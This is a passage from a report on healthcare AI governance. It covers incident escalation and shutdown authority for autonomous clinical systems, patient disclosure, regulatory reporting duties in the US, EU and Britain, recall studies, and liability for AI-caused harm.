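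In May, CHAI (2026) followed with eight playbooks that turn the guidance into basic controls, which each organisation adapts to its own circumstances. In its outline for community clinics, CHAI tells them to define escalation and override paths, create a process for reporting incidents and set clear criteria for retiring a tool. A week after the playbooks came out, the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification for hospitals. It covers how an organisation governs AI and does not validate any product, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*. Hughes (2026) reports in *Hackensack Meridian Health first to earn Joint Commission’s responsible health AI certification* that Hackensack Meridian Health was the first organisation to earn it.

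Hospitals still need rules precise enough for staff to follow in the middle of the night. Duke Health, for example, escalates high-severity events to its AI leadership "in a timely fashion", according to Joyce and colleagues, which leaves room for disagreement about how soon that is. The following table is a proposal, not a published standard. The clinical owner is the clinician answerable for the tool, and the duty safety officer is a senior clinician on call.

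| Worst harm, actual or likely | Recurrence | Action | Who decides | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None or mild | One case | Save the evidence and search for similar cases | Clinical owner | 5 working days |
| None or mild | Repeated, or above the agreed limit | Restrict the task or patient group involved | Patient safety lead | 2 working days |
| Moderate | One case | Hand over all similar cases | Clinical owner | 24 hours |
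| Moderate | Repeated | Restrict the system or revert to an earlier version | Patient safety lead | 4 hours |
| Severe or death | One case | Stop the function involved and look for other patients at risk | Duty safety officer | 1 hour |
| Severe or death | Repeated, or an unknown number of patients at risk | Stop the whole system and inform the chief executive and the board | Duty safety officer | At once |

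The deadline runs from the first credible report, because confirming the cause could take weeks. Legal deadlines for reporting to outside bodies run separately. A near miss goes in the row for the harm it would probably have caused if nobody had caught it. Errors that the maker declared in advance count towards the agreed limit instead. Otherwise, the retinal software would have to stop after its first missed case.

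People will disagree about which row applies. When ten clinically trained reviewers in Chen and colleagues' pilot study judged whether 50 errors could cause at least moderate harm, they agreed only slightly more than chance would predict (kappa = 0.16). When people do disagree, the higher grade should apply for the first few hours.

The faulty update that ignored kidney function led to 40 dangerous prescriptions over two days. Suppose a pharmacist had rejected one of them six hours after the update and phoned the clinic. No patient had been hurt, but the likely harm was severe and nobody knew how many others were at risk, so the last row applies. If the clinic had stopped the system then, the fault would have affected about five patients, assuming the prescriptions were spread evenly.

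### Authority to stop the system

CDDO's *UK Public Sector · Reference Operating Model*, a British government model for public services, requires a named person who can pause, disable or override any AI component in use. For a clinical system, that person should be on duty whenever the system runs and should be able to stop it alone, without asking the vendor or the manager who bought it, since both have reasons to wait for more evidence. In Tyler, the hospital's physicist took the Therac-25 out of service while its maker still could not reproduce the fault.

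Restarting the system should need more people than stopping it. Joyce and colleagues recommend that the team overseeing a tool share as few members as possible with the team that runs it. The overseeing team is the better choice to approve a restart, because the people who run the tool may be under pressure to get it working again.

The objection to giving one person this power is that they will sometimes stop a safe system. How much that matters can be estimated. Let *p* be the probability that the fault is real, *h* the harm per day from continuing if it is, and *s* the harm per day from stopping. Stopping is better when:

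*p* × *h* > *s*

Suppose a real fault would seriously harm two patients a day, while stopping the system would seriously harm 0.2 patients a day (one every five days) because some people would run out of tablets. The officer should stop the system if the chance of a real fault is above 0.2 ÷ 2, or 10%. If fallback care cuts the harm from stopping by 90%, the threshold falls to 1%, so a hospital that has prepared for a stop can act on much weaker evidence.

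The officer also needs a reliable way to shut the system off. If the vendor runs the software on its own computers, the contract should let the hospital cut the connection. When staff stop a renewal service, they must also cancel the prescriptions already waiting in pharmacies' queues, which is easy to forget. A drill once or twice a year would show whether staff can shut off the system and cancel the prescriptions at night.

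Small clinics may struggle to provide any of this. By CHAI's figures, 72% of health systems use or are piloting AI tools, but fewer than 30% have a formal framework for governing them. Community clinics often have few compliance staff and little bargaining power with vendors. CHAI suggests that they share services with their peers, and a duty officer could be one of those services. A clinic that cannot find anyone to cover nights could run the system only during office hours.

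### Restricting, reverting or stopping

Restriction keeps the service going for patients who are probably safe. It works if the hospital can tell who is at risk. After the kidney fault, the service could hand over every patient with kidney disease or no recent kidney test and continue with the rest. It couldn't do the same for the fault involving old medicine lists, because the software can't detect which lists are out of date.

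Reverting to the previous version is quick, but it helps only if an update caused the problem. In the Toronto trial of the kidney ultrasound program, the image format had changed, so an earlier version would probably have failed as well. The vendor may also have withdrawn the old version, or the update may have fixed another dangerous fault. Staff should check for both problems before they need to revert.

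If neither option clearly protects patients, the hospital should stop the system. But with devices that keep people alive, a complete stop may be the most dangerous choice. When the usual defibrillator settings proved harmful, cardiologists restricted the devices with new settings instead of switching them off. An insulin pump is easier to stop because most patients can go back to choosing their own doses, if they still have a working meter and remember how.

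### Care while the system is off

Joyce and colleagues advise hospitals to plan a substitute workflow before they start using a tool, so that taking it offline doesn't disrupt care. The plan has to include enough staff. Suppose the renewal service receives 300 requests a day and uses the cautious setting, which hands over 28% of them, so the clinic has staff to review 84 a day. If the service stops, all 300 go to the clinicians, and the backlog grows by 216 a day. With the lenient setting, the clinic would have staff for only 30 reviews a day, and the backlog would grow by 270. Some of the staffing that a cautious threshold seems to waste is therefore useful as backup when the software is off.

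Clinicians should sort a backlog that large by urgency, starting with patients who are about to run out of a drug that is dangerous to stop suddenly, such as one for epilepsy. Pharmacists can give other patients a few days' supply where the law allows it. Requests for drugs that can safely wait should go last. The clinic should also record what happens to the patients who wait, because otherwise nobody can tell whether stopping the system did more harm than the fault.

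The plan should include conditions for restarting the system, written before anyone is under pressure to meet them. *Manage*, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk playbook, asks organisations to determine whether a system achieves its intended purpose and whether its use should proceed. Another passage of the playbook, reproduced on myctrl.tools, advises them to investigate why they deactivated a system and to set criteria for restarting it. For the renewal service, those criteria might include passing a test on the saved inputs from every affected patient, followed by a week in which clinicians approve each renewal. The service could then restart with a small group of low-risk drugs.

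### Telling patients

The Joint Commission and CHAI advise hospitals to notify patients "when appropriate" if AI directly affects their care, and to obtain consent where relevant. *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026), a commentary on the advice, points out that these qualifications don't settle when notification is appropriate or consent is relevant. Doctors don't usually tell patients which scalpel they will use, and it is unclear whether every radiology report needs a note about AI. The case for telling patients is clearer when the system is autonomous, because no clinician has approved the decision, and a patient who believes that a doctor made it has less reason to question it or to report a problem with the software.

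After a failure, patients need to know what to do next. Of the 40 people affected by the kidney fault, the two with serious bleeds and their families should hear from a clinician in person. The four who took the drug without harm may still be taking it, so they need a phone call the same day. The other 34 never received the drug, but they need a correct prescription and an explanation of the delay. The clinic shouldn't wait until it knows the cause to contact patients. It can tell them what happened, what it doesn't yet know and when it will call again.

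Disclosure is harder when nobody knows which patients the system failed. In the screening example, the retinal software cleared 8,732 people, 20 of whom had the disease. Writing to all of them would alarm about 436 healthy people for every person with the disease. If human readers rechecked the photographs with their usual accuracy, they would flag about 450 people, 16 of whom would have the disease. This assumes that people can spot the cases the software missed as easily as any others, which is optimistic.

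Checking first is better if it takes days, because it spares more than 8,000 people a frightening letter. If it would take months, the programme should write to everyone now, because some of the 20 could lose sight that treatment would save. Even after a quick check, the programme should tell the people it cleared about the problem and offer them another test. Otherwise the four whom the readers miss would never learn that their result was in doubt.

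## Reporting failures to regulators and safety bodies

A clinic can warn its own patients about a fault, but it can't reach patients at other clinics that use the same software. A regulator or safety body can, if somebody reports the failure. Who has to report depends mainly on whether the law treats the software as a medical device. If it does, the manufacturer has most of the reporting duties, even though a hospital usually sees the harm first.

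### Duties under device law

In the United States, a manufacturer must tell the FDA when it learns that one of its devices may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that would be likely to cause or contribute to such harm if it happened again. *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?*, a section of the Code of Federal Regulations, allows 30 calendar days from when the manufacturer learns of the event from any source. The manufacturer must also investigate each event and evaluate its cause. The limit drops to five working days if the manufacturer must act to prevent serious harm to the public, or if the FDA asks for faster reports.

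Hospitals have ten working days to report a death or serious injury, according to MedDeviceGuide, an online guide to device rules. They must report deaths to both the FDA and the manufacturer, but serious injuries only to the manufacturer. They don't have to report malfunctions, and doctors' offices don't have to report any of these. Anyone can report through MedWatch, the FDA's voluntary channel.

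In the European Union, Article 87 of Regulation (EU) 2017/745 requires manufacturers to report serious incidents to the national regulator. A manufacturer that isn't sure whether an incident qualifies must report it anyway, and can send an incomplete report first. Member states must encourage hospitals and doctors to report, but the regulation doesn't oblige them to do so. Some states have added reporting duties of their own.

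The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), which represents the national regulators, explains the terms in its non-binding guidance, *Questions and Answers on vigilance terms and concepts* (2023). The time limit for reporting runs from the day after any employee of the manufacturer, or of a contractor that handles its complaints, first hears of the event. Waiting for an investigation to finish does not justify a late report.

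Great Britain tightened its reporting rules in June 2025 and now has the same time limits as the European Union. Manufacturers report to the MHRA, while patients and clinicians can use the voluntary Yellow Card scheme. Northern Ireland follows the European regulation. Casus Consulting (2025) also lists new British guidance from June 2025 on reporting for particular types of device.

| Who must report | What | To whom | Time limit |
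|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer, US | Deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions | FDA | 30 calendar days, or 5 working days if urgent |
| Hospital, US | Deaths | FDA and manufacturer | 10 working days |
| Hospital, US | Serious injuries | Manufacturer | 10 working days |
| Manufacturer, EU and Great Britain | Serious public health threats | National regulator | 2 days |
| Manufacturer, EU and Great Britain | Deaths and unanticipated serious harm to health | National regulator | 10 days |
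| Manufacturer, EU and Great Britain | Other serious incidents | National regulator | 15 days |

The faulty update that ignored kidney function caused serious bleeds in two patients. Suppose the renewal service is legally a device and its vendor hears about the bleeds on Monday 1 June 2026. In the European Union, the report is due by 11 June if the vendor had not considered such bleeding in its risk analysis, and by 16 June if it had. If the update had reached clinics across the country, it might count as a serious public health threat, in which case the report would be due by 3 June. In the United States, the report is due by 1 July.

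The American process takes longer if the vendor hears about the bleeds from a hospital. A hospital that learns of them on 1 June has until 15 June to tell the vendor, which then has until 15 July to tell the FDA. The fault caused 20 dangerous prescriptions a day, so it would cause 880 over those 44 days, leading to about 44 serious bleeds if pharmacists kept catching the same share. A legally required report can warn others, but it is too slow to protect the clinic's own patients, so staff need to stop the system before they report.

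Some remedies are reportable too. MDCG counts returning to an earlier software version as a "field safety corrective action" if it is meant to reduce the risk of a serious incident. European manufacturers must report such an action before they take it, unless it is urgent.

### What the EU AI Act adds

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, creates a separate reporting duty for "high-risk" systems, which include many AI medical devices. *Article 73*, in the European Commission's text of July 2026, gives the system's provider 15 days to report a serious incident, or 10 if someone has died. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.

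For medical devices, Article 73 of the AI Act requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights. Manufacturers report deaths and injuries under device law alone, so they don't have to report the same injury twice. The duty to report rights breaches could apply to the earlier screening example, in which the retinal software met its declared sensitivity overall but missed 40% of cases in one ethnic group. If that breaches European equality law, the manufacturer would have to report it.

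Developers may find it hard to tell whether they have breached a obligation. Gomez and colleagues point out that a developer would first have to list every relevant obligation, work out what would breach each one, and decide what signs of a breach to look for in its own data.

The AI Act's application dates have also changed. Amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows that the main high-risk rules will now apply to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2028. They will apply to a separate list of sensitive uses, which includes emergency patient triage, from 2 December 2027.

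Article 73 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, as the amendments did not postpone it. But it binds only providers of high-risk systems, and the amendments postponed the rules that define those systems, so the reporting duty probably has no practical effect yet. Even after the new dates, a system already on the market stays outside these rules unless its design changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change.

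Article 73 may stop applying to medical devices. In December 2025 the Commission proposed moving devices to a different part of the AI Act, and Hogan Lovells, a law firm, concludes that very little of the Act would then apply to them. The July amendments did not move them. Taylor Wessing, another law firm, expects the coming revision of device law to settle whether they will move. If the proposal passes as written, device manufacturers would no longer have to report breaches of fundamental rights under Article 73.

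Where the duty does apply, hospitals must tell the provider "immediately" about a serious incident. The Commission's draft guidance of September 2025 interprets this as within 24 hours, according to Taylor Wessing (2025). During its investigation, the provider must inform the authorities before making any change to the system that could hide the cause. A provider that wants to repair a fault quickly should therefore keep a working copy of the faulty version, which investigators will need anyway. National authorities will receive most reports, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the Commission's AI Office will receive them from companies that build a system on their own general-purpose model.

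### Decision support outside device law

Device reporting covers only products that legally count as medical devices, and since 2016 American law has excluded some software that supports health professionals' decisions. Broadly, the exclusion applies if the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation instead of relying on the software. On 6 January 2026 the FDA published new guidance on how it interprets this exclusion. Goodman and Morgan write that many generative AI tools that suggest diagnoses or take medical histories could now reach clinics without FDA review, although they would probably have needed the agency's approval under its previous policy.

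Tools that device law doesn't cover are also exempt from its reporting rules. If such a tool leads a doctor to miss a heart attack and the patient dies, the vendor has no 30-day deadline to report it and the hospital doesn't have to report the death as a device event, so the FDA may never learn of it. The missing reports matter more because these tools also don't go through device review before launch.

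The argument for the exclusion is that a doctor who can see the reasons for a recommendation can reject a bad one. That is reasonable for a tool that cites a guideline the doctor can look up. It is less convincing for a fluent draft read in a busy clinic, where a doctor can easily miss an error, as physicians did in Ratwani's simulations. Goodman and Morgan also argue that showing the reasons isn't enough, because too much information can hide important details.

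An autonomous system shouldn't qualify for this exclusion, since no clinician reviews its recommendation. Its maker might still argue that the product isn't a device because it isn't meant to diagnose or treat anyone, as OpenAI says of its health chatbot. Other authorities can fill part of the gap, as Utah does by requiring monthly reports on its prescription pilot. But when a doctor asks a general chatbot about a methotrexate refill and nearly follows its dangerous advice, usually nobody is legally required to tell a regulator.

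### Which failures count

The law doesn't cover every way a product can harm a patient, even when the product is clearly a device. The woman who lost her sight after screening could have lost it for at least five reasons. The table gives one reading of how both sets of rules apply to her case, and a regulator could read them differently.

| Why she lost her sight | European device law | US device law |
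|---|---|---|
| An update garbled the images | Reportable, as a malfunction | Reportable, as a malfunction and an injury |
| She was one of the 3 in 100 people the maker declared it would miss | Probably not reportable | Not a malfunction, but arguably a reportable injury |
| The maker trained the software to predict referrals instead of disease | Probably not reportable if it performed as the maker intended | Arguably a reportable injury |
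| Staff knowingly used it on a patient outside its stated purpose | "Abnormal use", which the manufacturer only has to record | Arguably a reportable injury |
| The letter went to an old address | Not reportable unless sending letters is part of the product | Not reportable unless sending letters is part of the product |

The declared misses are the hardest case. RAPath's *21 CFR Part 803* paraphrases the American legal definition of a malfunction as a failure to meet performance specifications "or otherwise perform as intended". If the specification allows the software to miss 3 in 100 people with the disease, a single miss doesn't breach it. The manufacturer might still have to report the woman's blindness as a serious injury, because that duty doesn't depend on a malfunction. But somebody would have to connect her blindness with a reassuring test result from years earlier.

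European law is less clear. MDCG lists misdiagnosis and delayed treatment among the indirect harms that can make an incident serious, but a harmful miss is reportable only if it counts as an "incident", such as a malfunction, a design that misleads users, inadequate instructions or an undesirable side-effect. A miss within the declared rate is not obviously any of these. MDCG describes a side-effect as an unwanted medical manifestation in the body, and says that an unsuccessful treatment is not one.

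If a declared miss isn't an incident, it might not count towards the trend reports that manufacturers must file when incidents become more common. Regulation (EU) 2017/746 avoids this problem for tests on blood and other samples. Extending its rule on expected errors to all diagnostic software would be a simple improvement.

Under MDCG's guidance, a user mistake that comes from inattention or poor training isn't an incident, but one that the design of the screen or alarm helped to cause is. The manufacturer usually judges the cause itself, and it avoids a report if it blames the user. If staff at several hospitals make the same mistake, inattention is probably not the whole explanation.

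The rules also differ on near misses. When a pharmacist stops a wrongly renewed blood thinner at the counter, the patient is unharmed. MDCG tells manufacturers to consider what might have happened in less fortunate circumstances, for instance if nobody had intervened, so a malfunction that a pharmacist caught can still be a serious incident. In the United States, the manufacturer would have to report the near miss only if the software malfunctioned and a repeat would be likely to cause serious harm. A hospital would not have to report it. Article 73 of the AI Act wouldn't cover it even for a product outside device law, because the Act's definition of a serious incident requires actual harm.

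### What FDA reports and recalls have revealed

Reporting works if it lets someone discover dangerous products and act in time. In a 2024 study in *npj Digital Medicine*, a MedStar Health team that included Ratwani reviewed 429 FDA reports on devices with AI functions. They judged that AI might have contributed to the event in 108 reports (25.2%), while another 148 (34.5%) contained too little information to tell. AI might therefore have contributed to anywhere from 0 to 60% of the events, a range too wide to guide a regulator.

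Babic, Cohen and colleagues examined the reporting system as a whole, using reports on about 950 AI devices authorised between 2010 and 2023. They concluded that the system is insufficient for assessing whether these devices are safe and effective. The 943 reports amount to about one per device, over periods of up to 14 years. The database can't show whether the devices rarely fail or people rarely report their failures.

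Recalls are another measure of whether problems come to light. A study in *JAMA Health Forum*, summarised in the American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 AI devices authorised up to November 2024 with recall records and found 182 recalls of 60 devices. The most common causes were errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Lead author Tinglong Dai said the "vast majority" of the recalled devices had not been through clinical trials.

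Most AI devices reach the American market without a trial, so most recalled devices would lack one even if trials made no difference. The lack of trials among recalled devices is therefore weak evidence that trials would have caught the faults. The share of early recalls is also partly due to timing, because a device authorised in early 2024 had not been in use long enough to have a late recall. The study counted only official recalls, so it would miss dangerous faults that vendors repaired with ordinary software updates.

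A later study followed each device from authorisation until its first recall or the end of August 2024, which takes account of the different follow-up times. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Fraser and colleagues (2026) found that 43 of 903 devices had a recall, after a median of 458 days. They then estimated hazard ratios, which compare the rate of recall at any given time between two groups:

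| Device characteristic | Hazard ratio | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| No information on clinical studies, compared with published studies | 1.39 | 0.84 to 3.52 |
| Flagged by a European research project's tool for finding safety reports | 4.28 | 1.01 to 13.10 |
| Flagged by both that tool and the FDA's database | 2.77 | 0.87 to 14.28 |
| Reports of incorrect use | 3.33 | 0.97 to 10.71 |

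The paper's conclusion that missing information about studies was associated with a higher chance of recall rests on weak evidence. The interval around the estimate runs from a slightly lower chance to more than a threefold increase, and 43 recalls are too few for any analysis of this kind to be precise. The higher recall rate among devices with safety reports is a little more encouraging, because it suggests that the reports identify some products with real problems. It doesn't prove that the reports prompted the recalls, since a manufacturer that discovers a fault may file reports and start a recall at the same time.

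The two recall studies cover much the same devices, so they don't independently confirm each other. Neither can reveal harm that nobody noticed. A defect that makes a device stop working is likely to lead to a recall, but software that misses a few more cancers each year may never be recalled. The low recall rates, 6.3% in the first study and 4.8% in the second, are therefore poor evidence that the remaining devices are safe.

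### Voluntary channels

Since 1972, ECRI, an American patient-safety non-profit, has run a confidential channel for reporting problems with medical technology. In August 2026 it expanded the channel to cover AI explicitly, including near misses and software that isn't legally a device. *ECRI Calls on Health Systems to Report Clinical AI Errors and Malfunctions* (Pennic, 2026) describes how ECRI's engineers and clinicians investigate each report and contact the organisation that sent it. If the problem could affect others, ECRI sends a hazard alert to manufacturers, hospitals and regulators such as the FDA.

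A hospital can report a faulty chatbot to ECRI without first working out whether it legally counts as a device. Someone who knows the equipment then asks for any missing details, which might have helped clarify some of the 148 reports that the MedStar researchers couldn't interpret. But ECRI can't order a recall or make a vendor hand over its logs, and it depends on hospitals to notice failures and choose to report them.

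An ECRI survey suggests how many AI errors might be overlooked. Among 124 hospital leaders responsible for quality, safety, risk or compliance, 31% had come across an AI output in the past year that they thought was wrong or misleading, and another 35% were unsure. About 11 people (9%) confirmed that an error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. These figures count people who recalled an error, so they can't be used to calculate an error rate. Leaders also may not hear about mistakes that doctors quietly correct.

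The OECD's incident monitor searches the web for media reports of AI incidents and classifies them (Wei and Heim, 2025, *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*). It needs no cooperation from hospitals or vendors, and it can pick up a lawsuit or scandal in any country where the press covers it. However, it over-represents dramatic events and famous companies. Twenty missed cases of eye disease spread across twenty clinics wouldn't make the news. The monitor can also count harm that never happened, as it did with the test of ChatGPT Health.

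Databases that accept submissions from the public, such as the AI Incident Database, can add cases that journalists miss. Wei and Heim find that these databases often lack the information needed to learn from an event, and that industry and government have not committed to them. Most of the AI Incident Database's leading contributors come from civil society. A clinician could use these databases to check whether someone else has seen a similar failure, but not to estimate how often it happens.

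### Who should report, and in confidence or in public

A reporting system can help people learn from failures or hold someone responsible for them. Wei and Heim examined nine industries, including aviation, nuclear power and healthcare, and found that few systems do both, partly because the threat of a fine discourages voluntary reports. They suggest separate systems for the two goals.

Under a two-channel reporting system for autonomous clinical AI, vendors and the organisations that run the software would have to report deaths, serious injuries and dangerous faults to a regulator, whether or not the product is legally a medical device. Staff and patients could voluntarily report anything worrying to a separate body that cannot fine or discipline them. A nurse's account could stay confidential while the product, version and type of fault became public.

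Confidential reports are more useful than anonymous ones because an investigator can ask the reporter questions. Anonymity may still be necessary for a vendor's employee who fears losing their job. It makes sense to offer both, and to treat an anonymous report as a reason to look for evidence elsewhere.

Reports should come from people who see different parts of the same failure. A pharmacist sees the wrong prescription, the patient knows which tablets they took, and the vendor knows which version was running. American aviation has at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different groups of workers. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that aviation's reporting systems capture 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports in the main database and added details to another 7%. A clinical reporting system would be unlikely to reach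 91%, because bird strikes are much easier to notice than bad medical advice. Reports of the same event would also need a shared case number so that the event isn't counted more than once.

### Handling near misses

Compulsory reports for every near miss would overwhelm a regulator. If a prescription renewal service relies on outdated medicine lists, for example, pharmacists may reject hundreds of its prescriptions for the same reason. European medical device law already allows periodic summary reports for similar serious incidents with a known cause, if the regulator agrees to the format and frequency. Vendors of clinical AI could report near misses in the same way, with a full report on the first case of each fault and a monthly count after that. They should send another full report if the count rises sharply, a patient is hurt or a repair fails.

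Much of the counting could be automatic. When a pharmacist rejects a renewal, the pharmacy's software could send the reason and the version number to the operator, so nobody has to fill in a form or suspect AI. Pharmacists can reject prescriptions for harmless reasons, such as a drug shortage, so someone would have to check a sample of the records before treating the total as a count of near misses.

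### Counting uses and estimating what is missing

The number of reports means little without the number of uses, as the argument over the TruDi surgical system shows. Suppose one renewal service has 40 reports of harm in a year from 4 million decisions, and another has 10 from 50,000. Their rates are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 5,000, so the service with fewer reports has 20 times the rate. Regulators could require vendors to supply the number of decisions every month for each version and clinic.

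The right denominator for a failure rate depends on the harm. The number of decisions suits prescription renewals, but for an implanted defibrillator it makes more sense to use the total years that patients have spent with the device. For missed diagnoses, the best denominator is the number of people who had the disease, which may take years to establish. A chatbot's operator could make its failure rate look lower by counting messages instead of conversations, so the regulator should choose the denominator.

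Even with a good denominator, the rate covers only harm that somebody reported. Comparing two independent sources gives an estimate of the rest. Suppose staff report 30 harmful decisions in a month, phone calls to patients uncover 20, and six appear on both lists. Staff reported six of the 20 cases that the calls found, or 30%. If staff reported 30% of all harmful decisions, the total is about 30 ÷ 0.3 = 100. The two lists contain 44 different cases, so about 56 remain unknown.

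This estimate assumes that appearing on one list doesn't make a case more likely to appear on the other. Severe harm is easier for both staff and patients to notice, which would make the two lists overlap more and the estimate too low. The estimate is also very uncertain because the lists share only six cases. An estimate of about 100 is still more useful to a regulator than a staff count of 30 presented as complete.

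## Who is responsible when a patient is harmed

Reporting a failure to a regulator may protect future patients, but it does not compensate the patient who was harmed. That patient can sue a clinician or hospital for negligence, sue the maker of the system over a defective product, or complain to the body that licenses the clinician. These routes were developed for cases in which a person made a bad decision or a physical product broke, but an autonomous system can harm someone without either happening.

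People also confuse legal liability with other kinds of responsibility. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a 2026 review, separates liability from the clinician's duty to check the software's output, the hospital's duty to govern its tools, and the vendor's duties regarding accuracy and updates. In one study it covers, radiologists were responsible for diagnosing blood clots in the lungs, but it remained unclear who was accountable for 12 missed cases.

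### What the patient has to prove

| | Negligence | Product liability | Professional discipline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against whom | A clinician, hospital or company | The maker, and sometimes an importer or seller | A licensed professional |
| What the case must show | Carelessness that caused an injury | A defect that caused an injury | Conduct below the profession's standards |
| Possible result | Compensation | Compensation | A warning, limits on practice, or loss of the licence |

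*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) describes the same basic test for negligence in the United States and Germany. The patient normally has to prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, breached it, and so caused the injury. A breach means falling short of what a competent practitioner would have done in the circumstances. An American jury usually decides whether there was a breach after hearing experts from each side, while a German judge appoints an independent expert, whose opinion often settles the question. A hospital is generally liable for its employees' negligence, and it can also be negligent itself, for instance by launching a tool without testing it.

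In a product claim, the patient doesn't have to show that anyone was careless. American law recognises defects in manufacture, design and warnings. For software the design usually matters most, and many states expect the patient to show that the maker could have used a safer practical design. Some American courts have also doubted that software counts as a product, and the maker of a medical device can usually meet its duty to warn by warning the doctor instead of the patient. Federal law blocks many claims over devices that went through the FDA's strictest review, though few AI devices have.

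A disciplinary case decides whether a professional should go on practising. The patient can start one with a complaint, but the licensing body runs it and the patient gets no money. The licensing body has no power over software, because software holds no licence. The American Medical Association (AMA) has adopted a policy against licensing software as a physician, according to AMA's *Who can be licensed as a physician?* The licensing body could act only against a professional who chose, supervised or relied on the system.

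### When no clinician made the decision

If a doctor overlooks a dangerous combination of drugs, an expert can compare that doctor with a careful colleague. Courts have no settled comparable standard for software. A patient harmed by an autonomous system therefore has to examine the conduct of the people who chose it, set its thresholds, decided how many clinicians would be on call and read the early complaints. Some of them may have been careless, but the evidence will be in contracts and committee minutes rather than the patient's chart, and the vendor may hold the only logs.

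Developers have sometimes escaped liability because a doctor was involved. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, describes a wrongful death case in Alabama over a tool that screened for heart abnormalities. The developer was not liable because its licence agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. A company whose product acts without a doctor can hardly make that argument.

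Causation can be the hardest part to prove. Courts generally ask whether the breach more likely than not caused the injury. In the earlier screening example, the retinal software missed twenty people instead of the expected ten, so there was only an even chance that any one miss was avoidable. An even chance falls short of the legal standard, so all twenty patients could lose in court, although software that met its specification would have found about ten of them. With one more miss, the chance would be 11 in 21, or 52%, and all 21 could win, including the ten whom the software would have missed anyway. A patient's case becomes much stronger if a version that meets the specification finds the disease in her photographs, but probably only the vendor can run that test.

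### One missed interaction, three arrangements

Suppose a 68-year-old woman takes warfarin, a blood thinner, and develops a urinary infection. An AI system chooses trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that can greatly strengthen warfarin's effect. Her record lists the warfarin, but the system misses the interaction. A pharmacy dispenses the tablets, and six days later she has a bleed in the brain.

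| Arrangement | Her strongest claim | The likely defence |
|---|---|---|
| A doctor approved the prescription | Negligence by the doctor, for which the employer usually pays | The software gave no warning |
| A doctor had ten minutes to cancel it | Negligence by the hospital if ten minutes was unrealistic, otherwise by the doctor | An alert appeared and nobody objected |
| No clinician was involved | Defective design, or negligence by whoever launched the service | The system stayed within its declared error rate |

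When a doctor has approved the prescription, the patient's case against the doctor is fairly simple. Standard drug references list the interaction, so an expert could easily testify that a careful doctor would have caught it. The doctor can't easily excuse the mistake by saying the software missed it too, because the doctor was asked to catch such errors. The patient could also sue the vendor, which would point to the doctor's approval.

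If the doctor could only have intervened, her responsibility depends on how hard it would have been to do so. A doctor who receives 240 alerts in an eight-hour shift has two minutes for each, with no breaks and no other patients. A hospital that set up the work this way is more to blame than the doctor who missed one alert. But if the screen showed the warfarin prominently and only five alerts came in that day, the doctor is about as responsible as one who had approved the prescription. Her lawyers would need a record of how the alert appeared, how long it stayed open and how many others were waiting.

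This patient may still have a good case even though no clinician was involved. Pharmacy computers have blocked known drug interactions for decades, so she can point to a safer design that the developer could easily have used. The operator would also struggle to justify launching a prescribing service without that check. Her claim would be far harder if the system had instead misread an ambiguous scan, because she would have no such obvious alternative to cite.

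A licensing body might investigate the doctor in the first two arrangements. In the third, it would have nobody to investigate except perhaps a physician who oversaw the service. The pharmacist who dispensed the antibiotic may also be liable in all three.

### Who should bear the cost

In October 2026 the AMA published a framework that gives physicians, developers and healthcare organisations distinct responsibilities. Vaidya (2026) reports in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* that the association argues physicians shouldn't have to be the safeguard against patient harm from clinical AI when they don't control much of its development and use. It wants accountability to fall on whoever is best placed to understand a tool's risks and prevent the harm.

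In November the AMA went further and called for federal and state laws to protect physicians when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. Bettelheim reports that the AMA also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. If a hospital, insurer or vendor requires physicians to use a particular product, that organisation should be responsible for the harm.

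The best argument for the AMA's position is that a developer can correct a fault for every patient at once, while a doctor can catch it only one patient at a time. A doctor may also have no way of knowing that the system worked from incomplete laboratory results. But a shield for doctors who use the system "as intended" would also cover the doctor who approved the antibiotic and missed a textbook interaction, which would remove a reason to read before approving. *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (2026) describes a related worry, that clinicians who share responsibility with many others may feel less accountable and check less carefully. The shield is easier to defend if it covers only errors that a careful doctor could not have noticed.

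Hospitals and the companies that build the most advanced models disagree over who will control AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by themselves, and who will be responsible for them. Brian Anderson, who runs the Coalition for Health AI, calls the dispute "a standoff" in *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026). In most American states, the healthcare provider is liable when something goes wrong with an AI tool. Hospitals also fear that an agent could act outside their protected systems and expose patients' records. Their complaint is fair, since they carry the risk of models they can't inspect. But a hospital chooses the tool, which patients it is used on and the staffing, and the more control it gains over an agent, the weaker its case for making the developer pay.

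Tanner gives only Anderson's side of this dispute. Other developers have argued that their products don't make the medical decision. The Alabama licence agreement included this argument, and OpenAI makes it when it describes its health chatbot as unsuitable for diagnosis. The argument is reasonable when users can check the tool's work, but much less so when the company knows that patients act on the answers alone. AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, is resisting new regulatory burdens more than lawsuits. It wants the FDA to keep its current approach to generative AI devices and avoid monitoring requirements that don't account for a product's actual risk. The objection to uniform monitoring is sound, but a maker often can't know the actual risk without monitoring.

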